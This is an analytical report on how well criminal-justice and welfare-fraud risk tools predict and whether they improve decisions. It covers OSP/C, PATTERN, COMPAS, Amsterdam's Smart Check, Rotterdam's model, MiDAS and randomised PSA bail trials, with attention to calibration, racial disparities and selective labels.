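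The new offences also seem to explain the under-prediction. Emeagi and colleagues studied about 22,000 men with a history of sexual offending who were under supervision on 30 June 2018. OSP/C predicted that 0.95% would commit a contact offence within two years, and 1.37% did so. When only direct offences are counted, the actual rate falls to 0.73%, below the prediction.

Emeagi and colleagues call the tool "well-calibrated overall" on these figures, though the gap between 0.95% and 1.37% would count as a small miscalibration on the ministry's own scale. Their group includes many men who had already gone months or years without reoffending, whereas the "very large" miscalibration Craik and colleagues report is for men just starting supervision.

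This is a case of drift, in which a tool loses accuracy because the population or its behaviour has changed since analysts built it. The crime that OSP/C had to predict changed, and the change has continued. The share of men under supervision with an indirect offence against a child on their record rose from 13% in 2018 to 19% in 2022. The tool's age alone doesn't explain the problem, since OGRS3 uses data from early 2002 and still ranks people well. That is probably because a person's age and criminal record remain good guides to general reoffending.

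HMPPS decided to replace both sexual offending tools with new versions. OSP/DC predicts direct contact offences against adults and children, and OSP/IIC predicts indecent images offences together with indirect offences against children. The Ministry of Justice published the studies and the decision on 1 February 2024 (*Actuarial prediction of sexual reoffending*, 2024). HMPPS planned to have the new versions in use within ten weeks, according to its policy document, *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending*.

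The reported C-index for contact offending rose from 0.664 to 0.743 with the new direct contact tool, but nearly all of this gain came from no longer counting the offences that were hardest to predict. When the old and new tools predicted the same direct offences, their risk bands did almost equally well. The second new tool was an improvement, because it predicted indirect offences better than either old tool in all 1,000 resampled versions of the data.

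HMPPS also said that the new tools would eliminate the gaps between predicted and actual rates. The main published results compare how well the tools rank people, which cannot show whether predicted rates match actual ones. The analysts had also studied the 2018 test data before they designed the new tools. A later group of offenders would provide a stronger test of both claims.

### PATTERN in US federal prisons

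The Bureau of Prisons has used PATTERN since January 2020, under a law that also requires a yearly review. PATTERN consists of four tools, which predict general and violent reoffending separately for men and women. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* reported AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79. The 2023 review, published in August 2024, found AUCs of 0.745 to 0.776 for 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. Of the men rated minimum risk for general reoffending, 9.6% had a new arrest or returned to federal prison within three years. The rates were 31.4% for low risk, 58.9% for medium and 77.5% for high.

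The tools that predict violent rearrest are much less useful for identifying individuals, because violent rearrest is less common. Of the men rated medium or high risk, 32% had a violent rearrest within three years. The figure for women was 18%, and the tool missed 76% of the women who had a violent rearrest. Because violent rearrest is uncommon, the women's tool could make this many errors and still have an AUC of 0.745, which the review describes as strong.

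Of the men whose risk level fell between their first and last assessments in prison, 35.5% reoffended within three years of release on the general measure, compared with 47.4% of those whose level stayed the same and 64.8% of those whose level rose. These differences support rescoring people during a sentence. They are weaker evidence that prison programmes reduce crime, because men who complete programmes may already be more determined to change.

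A year after prisons began using PATTERN, the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) identified errors in how the tool's developers had scored, coded and defined several items. The Bureau of Prisons corrected the misprints on its forms but kept the old item weights until it adopted a rebuilt version in April 2022. So for more than two years, scores that affected release dates used weights derived from faulty data.

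PATTERN's developers counted prisoners on a waiting list for high school classes as not participating, but in daily use the bureau counts them as enrolled. This takes one point off a man's general score and three off a woman's, which can change the risk level of someone near a cut-off.

None of the four reviews up to August 2024 is a full prospective test, because analysts calculated the scores afterwards from old records of people released before PATTERN existed. The 2019 group comes from later years than the data used to build the tool, so it is a fairer test than reusing that data. But it doesn't measure the errors staff make when they score people or how early release affects reoffending. The next review was due to cover people released in the year to September 2020, including the first whom prisons had scored with PATTERN. This group's follow-up years include the pandemic.

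The most serious finding is that the same PATTERN score corresponds to different risks for different racial groups. At the same general score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men, Hispanic men 4.3 points less likely and Asian men 9.3 points less likely, so the tool over-predicted their risk compared with white men's. Among women, the gaps were 7.9 points for Black women and 4.4 for Hispanic women. The gap for Asian women was 9.9 points, but it could be due to chance because there were only 96 of them. The tool under-predicted risk for Native Americans, by 12.5 points for men and 11.1 for women. The men's violent tool under-predicted for Black men, whose risk was 4.9 points higher than that of white men with the same score.

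The gap for Black women grew from 6.9 points among people released in 2018 to 7.9 among those released in 2019. Changes in arrest rates may have caused some of this increase, but they can't explain all of the over-prediction, because it already existed in the data used to develop PATTERN. The National Institute of Justice calls the disparity its leading concern about the tool. Changes to the cut-offs in 2022 reduced the disparity's effect on who counts as high risk, but did not reduce the over-prediction.

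### The COMPAS dispute and the arithmetic behind it

The best-known argument about race and risk scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to assess defendants. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which compared the scores with rearrests over two years. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

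Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the scores meant much the same thing for both groups. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were rearrested. Both sides' figures were correct, but they disagreed about which figures measure fairness.

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, explained the conflict in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Let *p* be a group's base rate, *h* the hit rate and *m* the miss rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag. In a group of *N* people there are *pN* reoffenders, and the tool flags (1 − *m*)*pN* of them. If a share *h* of all flags are correct, there must be (1 − *h*)/*h* wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

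$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-h}{h}\times(1-m)$$

If two groups have the same hit rate and the same miss rate, only the first term can differ between them. A higher base rate then forces a higher false positive rate. Suppose a tool has a hit rate of 60% and a miss rate of 40% in both of these groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
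| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A person in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B. The tool's designers could equalise the false positive rates, but only by making the hit rates or the miss rates unequal. All three can be equal only if the two groups reoffend at the same rate, or if the tool flags nobody wrongly or catches no reoffenders. The same arithmetic applies to a judge who sorts defendants into risky and safe without a tool.

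ProPublica's side can argue that defendants who will not reoffend have a right to the same protection from a wrong label whatever their race, and that the base rates may partly reflect where police make arrests. Northpointe's side can argue that judges need a given score to mean the same risk for everyone, and that equal false positive rates would generally require different cut-offs for different races. Goel and co-authors, quoted by the National Institute of Justice, argue that differences in false positive rates often reflect the populations more than any bias in the algorithm.

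Different base rates don't fully explain every gap in false positive rates, however. PATTERN's general tool for men wrongly flagged 41% of the Black men who did not reoffend and 19% of the white men who did not, a gap of 22 points. The groups' base rates were 50.0% and 43.2%. If the tool's overall hit rate of 68% and miss rate of 30% had applied to both groups, the false positive rates would have been about 33% and 25%, a gap of 8 points. The rest of the gap arises because the tool missed 23% of Black reoffenders but 37% of white ones, and its flags were correct less often for Black men (66% against 72%). PATTERN therefore falls short on Northpointe's test as well as ProPublica's, although the difference in hit rates is much smaller.

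### Arrests and convictions are not the same as crimes

All these figures compare scores with official records, which miss undetected crimes and can be late. Emeagi and colleagues report that the median time from a sexual offence to a conviction was 769 days in mid-2022, so some offences from the follow-up period had probably not reached a verdict when the analysts collected their data. The true reconviction rate for contact sexual offences was therefore probably above the recorded 2.16%, which would make OSP/C's under-prediction larger.

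PATTERN's general measure counts rearrests and returns to federal prison. Arrests are recorded sooner than convictions and capture more crime, but some of the people arrested did nothing wrong. Arrest rates also depend on policing. If 30% of people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and police arrest half of the reoffenders in one and 70% in the other, the rearrest rates will be 15% and 21%. A tool that predicted these rates perfectly would treat people in the second neighbourhood as 40% riskier. Checking its predictions against rearrests would make it look accurate, because the same bias would affect both.

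This makes racial comparisons especially hard to interpret. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, PATTERN's over-prediction of their actual offending is larger than the review measured. Similarly, some of the apparent under-prediction of serious offending by Black people in England and Wales could come from differences in charging or conviction. Researchers can't tell how much from the records alone. In 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a reconviction measure for PATTERN. It would exclude arrests that didn't lead to a conviction, but it wouldn't correct for differences in whom the police arrest.

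### How reliable are the other studies?

The official reviews are more thorough than most research on risk tools. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 validation studies of 11 tools. In independent studies with more than 500 people, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Most of the studies did not report calibration or false positive rates, so readers could not detect errors like those in OSP/C's or OxRec's probabilities. Most also had a high risk of bias, partly because of how researchers had analysed the data.

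Fazel and colleagues also found that performance tended to look better in small studies and in those whose authors included the tool's developers. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2023) present *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* as the first external validation of PATTERN, but the National Institute of Justice pays Labrecque and Hester as consultants to carry out its official reviews of the tool. Those reviews have published unfavourable findings, including the racial disparities, which is a good sign of independence, but researchers with no role in PATTERN would provide a stronger check.

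## How well do welfare fraud models find fraud?

Welfare fraud models are harder to evaluate than the other forecasts covered so far. Police and courts record new offences whatever a person's risk score, but a welfare agency has to look for fraud itself, and it mostly looks where it already expects to find it. The fullest evidence comes from two Dutch cities that opened their models to journalists. In a live pilot, Amsterdam's model found faulty applications at about the same rate as caseworkers had. Rotterdam's model did about 50% better than picking people at random, a modest gain for a model with 315 inputs.

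### From old investigations to a risk score

An agency starts with claims it has already investigated, recording what it knew about each claimant and what the investigator concluded. A learning program looks for patterns that separate the faulty claims from the rest and uses them to give each new claim a score, usually between 0 and 1. The agency then investigates every claim above a threshold, or as many of the highest-scoring claims as its investigators can handle. It can use their findings to train the next version. Rotterdam rebuilt its model every year with the latest results, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms.

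Agencies know outcomes only for the cases they acted on, a problem called selective labels that affects fraud models both in training and in use. Caseworkers chose which old files to investigate, so the model cannot learn from faults in the files they left alone. If they checked one group more closely, the model may also learn to associate that group with faults. Once the model is running, investigators concentrate on the claims it flags, and the agency learns little about the rest.

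The labels also cover more than fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained Rotterdam's model, found that the label "yes fraud" included accidental breaches of the rules as well as deliberate ones. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Beantwoording technische vragen commissie WIOSSAN*, the city's answers to councillors, explains that an irregularity can come from carelessness or disorganised paperwork. Amsterdam's model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. Even a perfectly accurate version of that model would have predicted which applications officials thought worth investigating.

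Before using a model, an agency normally tests it on old files that it kept out of the training data. Rotterdam did so, according to *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (Tweede Kamer, 2021), a set of government answers to Dutch MPs. Such a test catches a model that has memorised its training files. It doesn't measure how the model will perform on ordinary claimants, because the held-back files come from the same selected group of people as the training files. The municipality of Nissewaard dropped its welfare fraud model after the research institute TNO found a more basic fault, that the same input gave different results.

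### Amsterdam's Smart Check before the pilot

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening of welfare applications. A caseworker normally reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. According to a city adviser's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing (*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, Pulitzer Center, 2025). The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

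Its data scientists trained the model, an explainable boosting machine, on 3,400 past investigations. This type of model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a score. The 15 features included the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefit claims. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. An applicant who scored above 0.56 would go to an investigator.

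Lighthouse Reports audited the model and found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in daily practice. The first figure covers only files that someone had already picked out, and the second is the share that caseworkers picked, so the training data looked little like the applications the model would have to screen. An advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates objected in 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That figure may count only the fraud that caseworkers caught, since flagging 7% of applications and confirming a little under half of the flags would also give about 3%.

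When the city tested the original model, the false positive rate was 43.88% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 25.86% for Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports published enough of the results to calculate the others.

| Original model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Hit rate (flags that were correct) | 66.7% | 60.4% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
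| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Investigation-worthy according to the labels (derived) | 60% | 47% |
| Investigation-worthy applicants whom the model flagged (derived) | 59% | 44% |

Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were far more likely to face an investigation, yet a flag against a non-Dutch applicant was more often correct. The COMPAS dispute involved the same conflict between measures of fairness, and the city had to choose which measure to equalise. It chose the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. The base rates of 60% and 47% also show that these results come from a population with many suspicious files. Even in that population, the model missed more than half of the Dutch applicants it should have flagged.

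The city also ran the model on applications it had received between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Investigators did not recheck the applications the model didn't flag, so a faulty application that both the model and the caseworker had missed counted as a correct decision.

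Amsterdam then tested its caseworkers for bias too, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model, Amsterdam's data scientists gave more weight to training files labelled investigation-worthy for applicants with Western nationalities, and less to those for applicants with non-Western nationalities. They did the reverse for files with no problem. Suppose the files include 100 applicants with Western nationalities, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them labelled so. A common form of this reweighting counts each of the 40 as 1.25 files and each of the 60 as 0.83. Among the files with no problem, it counts each Western one as 0.83 and each non-Western one as 1.25, so that both groups end up with 50 investigation-worthy files out of 100.

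Reweighting makes a model more accurate if caseworkers had judged non-Western applicants more harshly, but less accurate if the groups really made errors at different rates. Amsterdam could not tell which was true from files that its own caseworkers had selected.

In the city's internal tests, the corrected model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants and was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. It also made results worse for full-time parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city had not looked for either problem, and had not checked results for parents at all.

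### The live pilot

Amsterdam used the reweighted model on all of the nearly 1,600 applications it received from June to August 2023 (Lighthouse Reports' dates), and its flags now had real consequences. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and the share of flags that proved justified barely changed. It did not achieve the city's main aim of fewer and better-targeted investigations.

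This result is less dismal than it sounds. An agency that investigates more people usually has to include less suspicious cases, so its hit rate should fall. If the rate holds steady instead, the agency finds more faulty applications, but it also investigates more people who have done nothing wrong, which the model was built to avoid.

The change in population probably explains most of the extra flags. If the original model's error rates for Dutch applicants held for 1,000 people, 70 of whom should be investigated, the model would correctly flag 31 and wrongly flag 240. It would send investigators 271 people, where caseworkers would have sent about 70, and its hit rate would drop from 60% to 11%. The actual pilot went better, perhaps because people with ordinary applications are easier to clear than the suspicious cases in the training data. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too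 low and that the city could easily have raised it.

The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing the original pattern. This bias was harder to explain, but the reweighting may have overcorrected, because live applicants may not have differed from each other in the same ways as people in the old files.

The gap between women and men may also have been partly due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged against 80 men, a gap that chance could easily produce. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the figures would be 293 and 240, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The three-month pilot was too small to settle whether the model treated women and men equally, which the city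 had made a condition of going ahead.

Accounts also differ on what the city compared the model with. The Pulitzer Center's story describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the earlier initial screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same people. If Lighthouse is right, the finding that the model was no better than caseworkers rests on comparing results from the summer of 2023 with results for different applicants in an earlier period.

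### Why Amsterdam stopped, and what the audit could not check

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. But Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, ended the project in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 to the consultancy Deloitte.

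The decision returned the initial screening to caseworkers. By the city's own analysis, they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as the pilot model had. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called going back to the old process "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

Stopping Smart Check was still reasonable on the evidence the city had, because the model had shown no gain in accuracy that could justify the remaining doubt about bias. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the model's register entry, lists it as out of use. But the text, last changed in September 2025, still claims that the model assesses applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally.

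Lighthouse Reports could check much of this but not all. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests that city staff ran on the real data. The city returned totals for eight demographic splits, three datasets, and the model before and after reweighting. The journalists had to trust those totals, but they saw no sign of manipulation, and the results largely agreed with the city's unpublished reports.

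They were more concerned that Amsterdam could not fully reproduce its own work. Staff could not recreate the original split between training and test files, and the results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions were essentially the same, but the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

### Rotterdam: better than chance

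Each year, Rotterdam used its model to score about 30,000 people already receiving welfare, and called in roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores for a review of their benefits. The model combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a person, and each new tree was built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Lighthouse Reports lists the model's inputs as including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city said in its register entry that the model did not process age or health status, but Lighthouse Reports' list is more reliable because it had the model file.

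Two assessments of the model differ, though they can both be fair. The city's internal evaluation found it 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist, reviewed the model's ROC curve, which plots correct flags against wrong ones at every threshold, and called the model "essentially random guessing".

Suppose that 12% of recipients have an irregularity and the model flags 10% of all recipients. If "50% better" refers to the hit rate, 18% of the flags are correct. The model then catches 15% of the irregular cases and wrongly flags about 9% of the other recipients. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, these rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The main reoffending tool in England and Wales scored 0.74 on a similar measure.

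The assumed 12% is close to what the city found after it paused the model, when reviews turned up irregularities in 13.8% of cases in 2022 and 10.6% in 2023. These figures are probably near the true base rate, because the city was choosing people at random by January 2023. At 12%, a thousand random reviews would find 120 irregularities, and a thousand model-selected reviews would find 180. The extra 60 are worth having, but the city would still review 820 people who had no irregularities and miss about 3,400 other recipients who did.

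Tips gave better results. In 2022 Rotterdam investigated 441 reports of possible fraud, and 36% led to a finding. The rate was 29% for reports from the public and 47% for those from colleagues and other institutions, which is probably more than twice the rate for the model's flags. These were targeted investigations, which may uncover more than a routine review. Tips are also limited to what people send in, whereas a model can rank every recipient. The fraud investigators never used the risk model.

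Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken* (2023), the city's privacy assessment for a planned successor to its model, contains the best-designed comparison in the Dutch record. Between 2018 and 2021, reviews of people the model had picked led to stopped or reclaimed benefits more often than reviews of people picked at random or by theme. Officials carried out every review in the same way and did not know how the city had selected the person. If they had known that a computer had flagged a file, they might have looked harder and found more.

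The comparison supports the assessment's claim that the model beat chance, but not its conclusion that the model had good predictive value. A model can beat chance and still be wrong about four people in five.

Rotterdam was slow to make such comparisons public. *Gekleurde technologie*, an April 2021 report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms outperformed older methods. In December 2021, after four years of using the model, the city gave councillors results for 2018 to 2020.

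For the successor, the city planned to train only on people it had picked at random in the previous five years. This removes the selection problem, because a random sample includes people whom no caseworker would have suspected. The assessment wrongly claims that a model trained this way is "by definition" more effective than random selection. A model can also pick up chance patterns in a random sample, and only a test on new cases can show whether they hold. The city planned such a test, but required the model to do only 1% better than random selection to count as effective.

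Rotterdam's fairness rules were much stricter. The city would drop any variable with a correlation of 0.3 or more with a protected characteristic such as age or gender. The people selected also had to match the makeup of all recipients. If 40% of recipients were women, for example, 40% of those called in had to be women. Rotterdam could not rule out that variables such as language skills were stand-ins for origin, and it abandoned the project.

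Lighthouse Reports tested the old model for this kind of problem by scoring each person in the training data twice, changing only one characteristic. Being female, young or a parent, or speaking poor Dutch, raised the score. The test could not show whether the higher scores matched more irregularities, and the city withheld the data needed to check.

### The UK's sample and Michigan's rules

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a large annual random sample of claims, an advantage that neither Dutch city had when it built its model. If DWP also ran its fraud models on those claims, it could compare their hit rate with the base rate and count the faulty claims they missed.

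One of those models uses machine learning to flag risky requests for universal credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. DWP's own fairness analysis, from February 2024, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model flagged. The campaign group Public Law Project obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. DWP defended the model by saying that an official always makes the final decision. This prevents automatic refusals, but people wrongly flagged may still wait longer for their money.

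In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a fraud detection system that relied mostly on fixed rules instead of learned patterns. Nobody checked its flags. One rule spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over its 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,000 in six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned about $460 in every week of the claim. MiDAS sent such people questions and could find them guilty of fraud if they did not reply, with penalties of four times the disputed amount. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on similar averaging.

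The agency later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the system had decided without human involvement and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. By then, the decisions had already cost people money. In all, Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people, according to the Pulitzer Center's story. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

MiDAS is weak evidence about machine learning, because a simple arithmetic error caused much of the damage, but it is better evidence about oversight. The Dutch models referred people to an official who could clear them, and the city could use each cleared case to judge the model's accuracy.

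### Money saved, by whose count?

Agencies often justify fraud detection by the money it saves, a figure that is much easier to inflate than a hit rate. Gemeente.nu's *Rotterdam zet ruim 1900 uitkeringen stop na grootschalige controle* reports that in 2018 Rotterdam ended the benefits of 1,904 people after large-scale checks and said it would pay out €12.6 million less as a result. That saving is an estimate of what the city would otherwise have paid, and it comes to about €6,600 a person, or roughly five months of benefit for a single adult at the 2024 rate.

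The estimate covers all of the city's checks, so it doesn't measure what the model added. If each irregularity found were worth €6,600, the 180 from a thousand model-selected reviews would save about €1.2 million. A thousand random reviews would have found 120, so the model would add about €400,000. That figure is probably too high, because many irregularities lead to a correction smaller than ending the benefit.

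Some of the savings would also have happened without a check. In 2023, more than 5,000 people in Rotterdam left welfare because they found work, began drawing a pension or moved, or for other reasons. If an agency stops paying someone in March who would have found a job in May, it can count only the payments up to May as savings.

Money that an agency claims back is easier to verify, and there is usually less of it. Rotterdam claimed back just over €750,000 in 2023, when it completed 874 fraud investigations, or about €860 per investigation. Collecting the money can take a long time, as DWP's slow recovery of universal credit debts shows. Agencies can also claim money from the wrong people. Michigan collected money from people it had falsely accused, and those sums looked like recovered fraud until the agency reviewed the cases.

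Amsterdam's projection of €2.4 million a year for Smart Check was based on even less evidence, because the city made it before the model had processed any live applications. The city assumed that the model would find a larger share of faulty applications than caseworkers did, but in the pilot it did not.

DWP's annual sample gives a firmer measure of savings, because any real saving should show up as a fall in overpayments. But the sample cannot show how much of any fall was caused by DWP's reviews of risky universal credit cases. To measure that, DWP would have to leave a randomly chosen group of risky cases unreviewed for a time and compare them with the risky cases it did review.

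## Do decisions improve when officials are given a forecast?

Randomised trials can show whether a forecast improves decisions. Researchers give officials the forecast in randomly chosen cases, withhold it in the rest, and compare what happens to the people concerned. In trials in American courts, risk scores changed bail decisions modestly but had no clear effect on crime. Two trials in child protection had more encouraging results. Evidence on epidemic forecasts is weaker, because no government could randomise its response to a pandemic.

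### Why an accurate score may not help

An accurate score improves outcomes only if officials act differently because of it and that change affects the result. Wisconsin's dropout scores, for example, ranked pupils well but may not have raised graduation rates.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses bail to explain why the action matters. After an arrest, a US judge can release the defendant without payment or require cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit to go free until trial. The paper sorts defendants into four types by how they would behave under each decision.

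| Type | Rearrested if released without bail? | Rearrested if given cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |
| Backlash | No | Yes |

A backlash case might be someone who cannot pay, loses a job while in jail and later turns to theft. A risk score estimates the chance of rearrest after release without bail, so it lumps the preventable and hopeless types together. The benefit of bail depends on a different sum:

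$$\text{risk} = P(\text{preventable}) + P(\text{hopeless})$$

$$\text{rearrests prevented by bail} = P(\text{preventable}) - P(\text{backlash})$$

Suppose that two groups each contain 100 defendants, 40 of whom would be rearrested if released without bail. Bail would prevent 20 of those rearrests in the first group and two in the second, and would cause none in either. A perfectly calibrated score gives both groups a 40% risk, even though bail would prevent ten times as many rearrests in the first group.

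### The bail trial in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rates defendants from 1 to 6 on the risk that they will miss a court date and on the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a high risk of violence. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. A local formula, the decision-making framework or DMF, turns the scores into a recommendation on bail and supervision. Dozens of US jurisdictions use the tool.

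Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the PSA between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. The commissioner, the court official who decides bail, received the PSA in a randomly chosen half of hearings, as did the prosecution and the defence. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found that commissioners moved towards the tool's recommendations. The change was clear among defendants who scored 5 for risk of new crime, the second-highest rating.

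| Decision for defendants scoring 5 | With the PSA | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 45% | 58% |
| Bail of up to $500 | 30% | 19% |
| Higher bail | 25% | 23% |

These decisions did not lead to less crime. Across all defendants, 28% committed a new crime before their case ended when the commissioner had the PSA, compared with 27% when the commissioner did not. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also showed no significant differences.

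Griffin and colleagues think the most likely explanations are that the PSA ranked defendants poorly in Dane County and that bail deterred few people. Defendants with higher scores were only modestly more likely to miss court. The researchers also estimated that the commissioner's decision could change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants.

If the 5% figure is right, even a perfect score could have cut new crime by at most about five percentage points, and the PSA could have cut it by far less. Among defendants scoring 5, the PSA led commissioners to require bail from an extra 13 per 100. If 5% of those 13 could be deterred, the change prevented fewer than one new crime per 100 defendants. A trial would need more than 100,000 defendants to detect an effect that small reliably. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit at this score but not a tiny one.

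*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of preliminary data, also found little overall effect. It found some signs that the PSA widened an existing gap between the sexes by leading to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky.

### Judge alone, algorithm alone, or both

The PSA could have improved decisions even if the crime rate didn't change, for example by sparing people from bail they didn't need. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested this on interim data from Dane County, covering 1,891 first arrests and decisions by one judge. They count it as an error if the judge releases someone without bail who then offends or misses court, or requires bail from someone who would have done neither.

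Selective labels hide the unnecessary bail decisions, but random assignment solves part of the problem. Let *q* be the share of defendants who would offend if released without bail, *M* the share whom the judge releases and who offend, and *G* the share whom the judge releases and who do not. The defendants wrongly given bail are all those who would have behaved well, 1 − *q*, minus the ones the judge released, *G*. The total error rate is therefore

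$$E = M + (1 - q - G)$$

Researchers can count *M* and *G* in both halves of the trial. They cannot count *q*, but random assignment makes it the same in both halves, apart from chance, so it disappears when they subtract one error rate from the other:

$$E_{\text{with}} - E_{\text{without}} = (M_{\text{with}} - M_{\text{without}}) - (G_{\text{with}} - G_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose that a judge without the score releases 76 of 100 defendants, 15 of whom offend, and with the score releases 74, 14 of whom offend. The number released who behave well falls from 61 to 60, so the total number of mistakes changes by (14 − 15) − (60 − 61), or zero. The score prevents one mistaken release but adds one unnecessary bail decision.

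In Dane County, the judge's error rate was essentially the same with and without the PSA for missed court dates, new crime and new violent crime.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for its error rate. But the range was narrow enough to show that following every PSA recommendation would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed. They also had Llama 3, an open-source language model, decide from the PSA's inputs, and it too was harsher than the judge. Much stronger language models now exist, but a model given only these few facts would still have less information about a defendant than the judge at the hearing.

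Whether the judge's leniency is better depends on how bad an unnecessary bail decision is compared with a mistaken release. For violent crime, the judge did clearly better than the PSA if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken release. For missed court dates, it had to be at least 1.63 times as bad. Below these thresholds, the data were too inconclusive to show which did better. The PSA alone did not do clearly better at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

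Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for rules on when to show judges the PSA. The best one they found for new crime would show it only when a defendant had high ratings on all three risks, and would reduce the error rate by about one percentage point.

### Utah and North Carolina

A second PSA trial, in four Utah counties, covered 9,855 first arrests. The researchers randomised by defendant, so each person stayed in the same group after any later arrest. Judges in those counties make the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing.

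Imai and colleagues found that Utah's judges were much stricter than the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommended, and that having the PSA made them somewhat more lenient. Their tables imply that judges released 18% of defendants without requiring cash bail when they did not have the PSA and 24% when they did. Over two years, about 16.3% of defendants in the group without the PSA and 17.1% in the group with it were arrested for a new crime, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

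The tool therefore spared about five more defendants in every 100 from cash bail, with no clear rise in crime. This is an improvement only if one gives substantial weight to the harm done by unnecessary bail, and Imai and colleagues confirm that the case for the PSA grows stronger as that weight increases.

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, had a similar experience after adopting the PSA in 2014. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that the county released more defendants and saw no increase in missed court dates or new charges. This is weaker evidence about the tool itself, because the county introduced other reforms at the same time and did not randomise. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on real bail and sentencing decisions.

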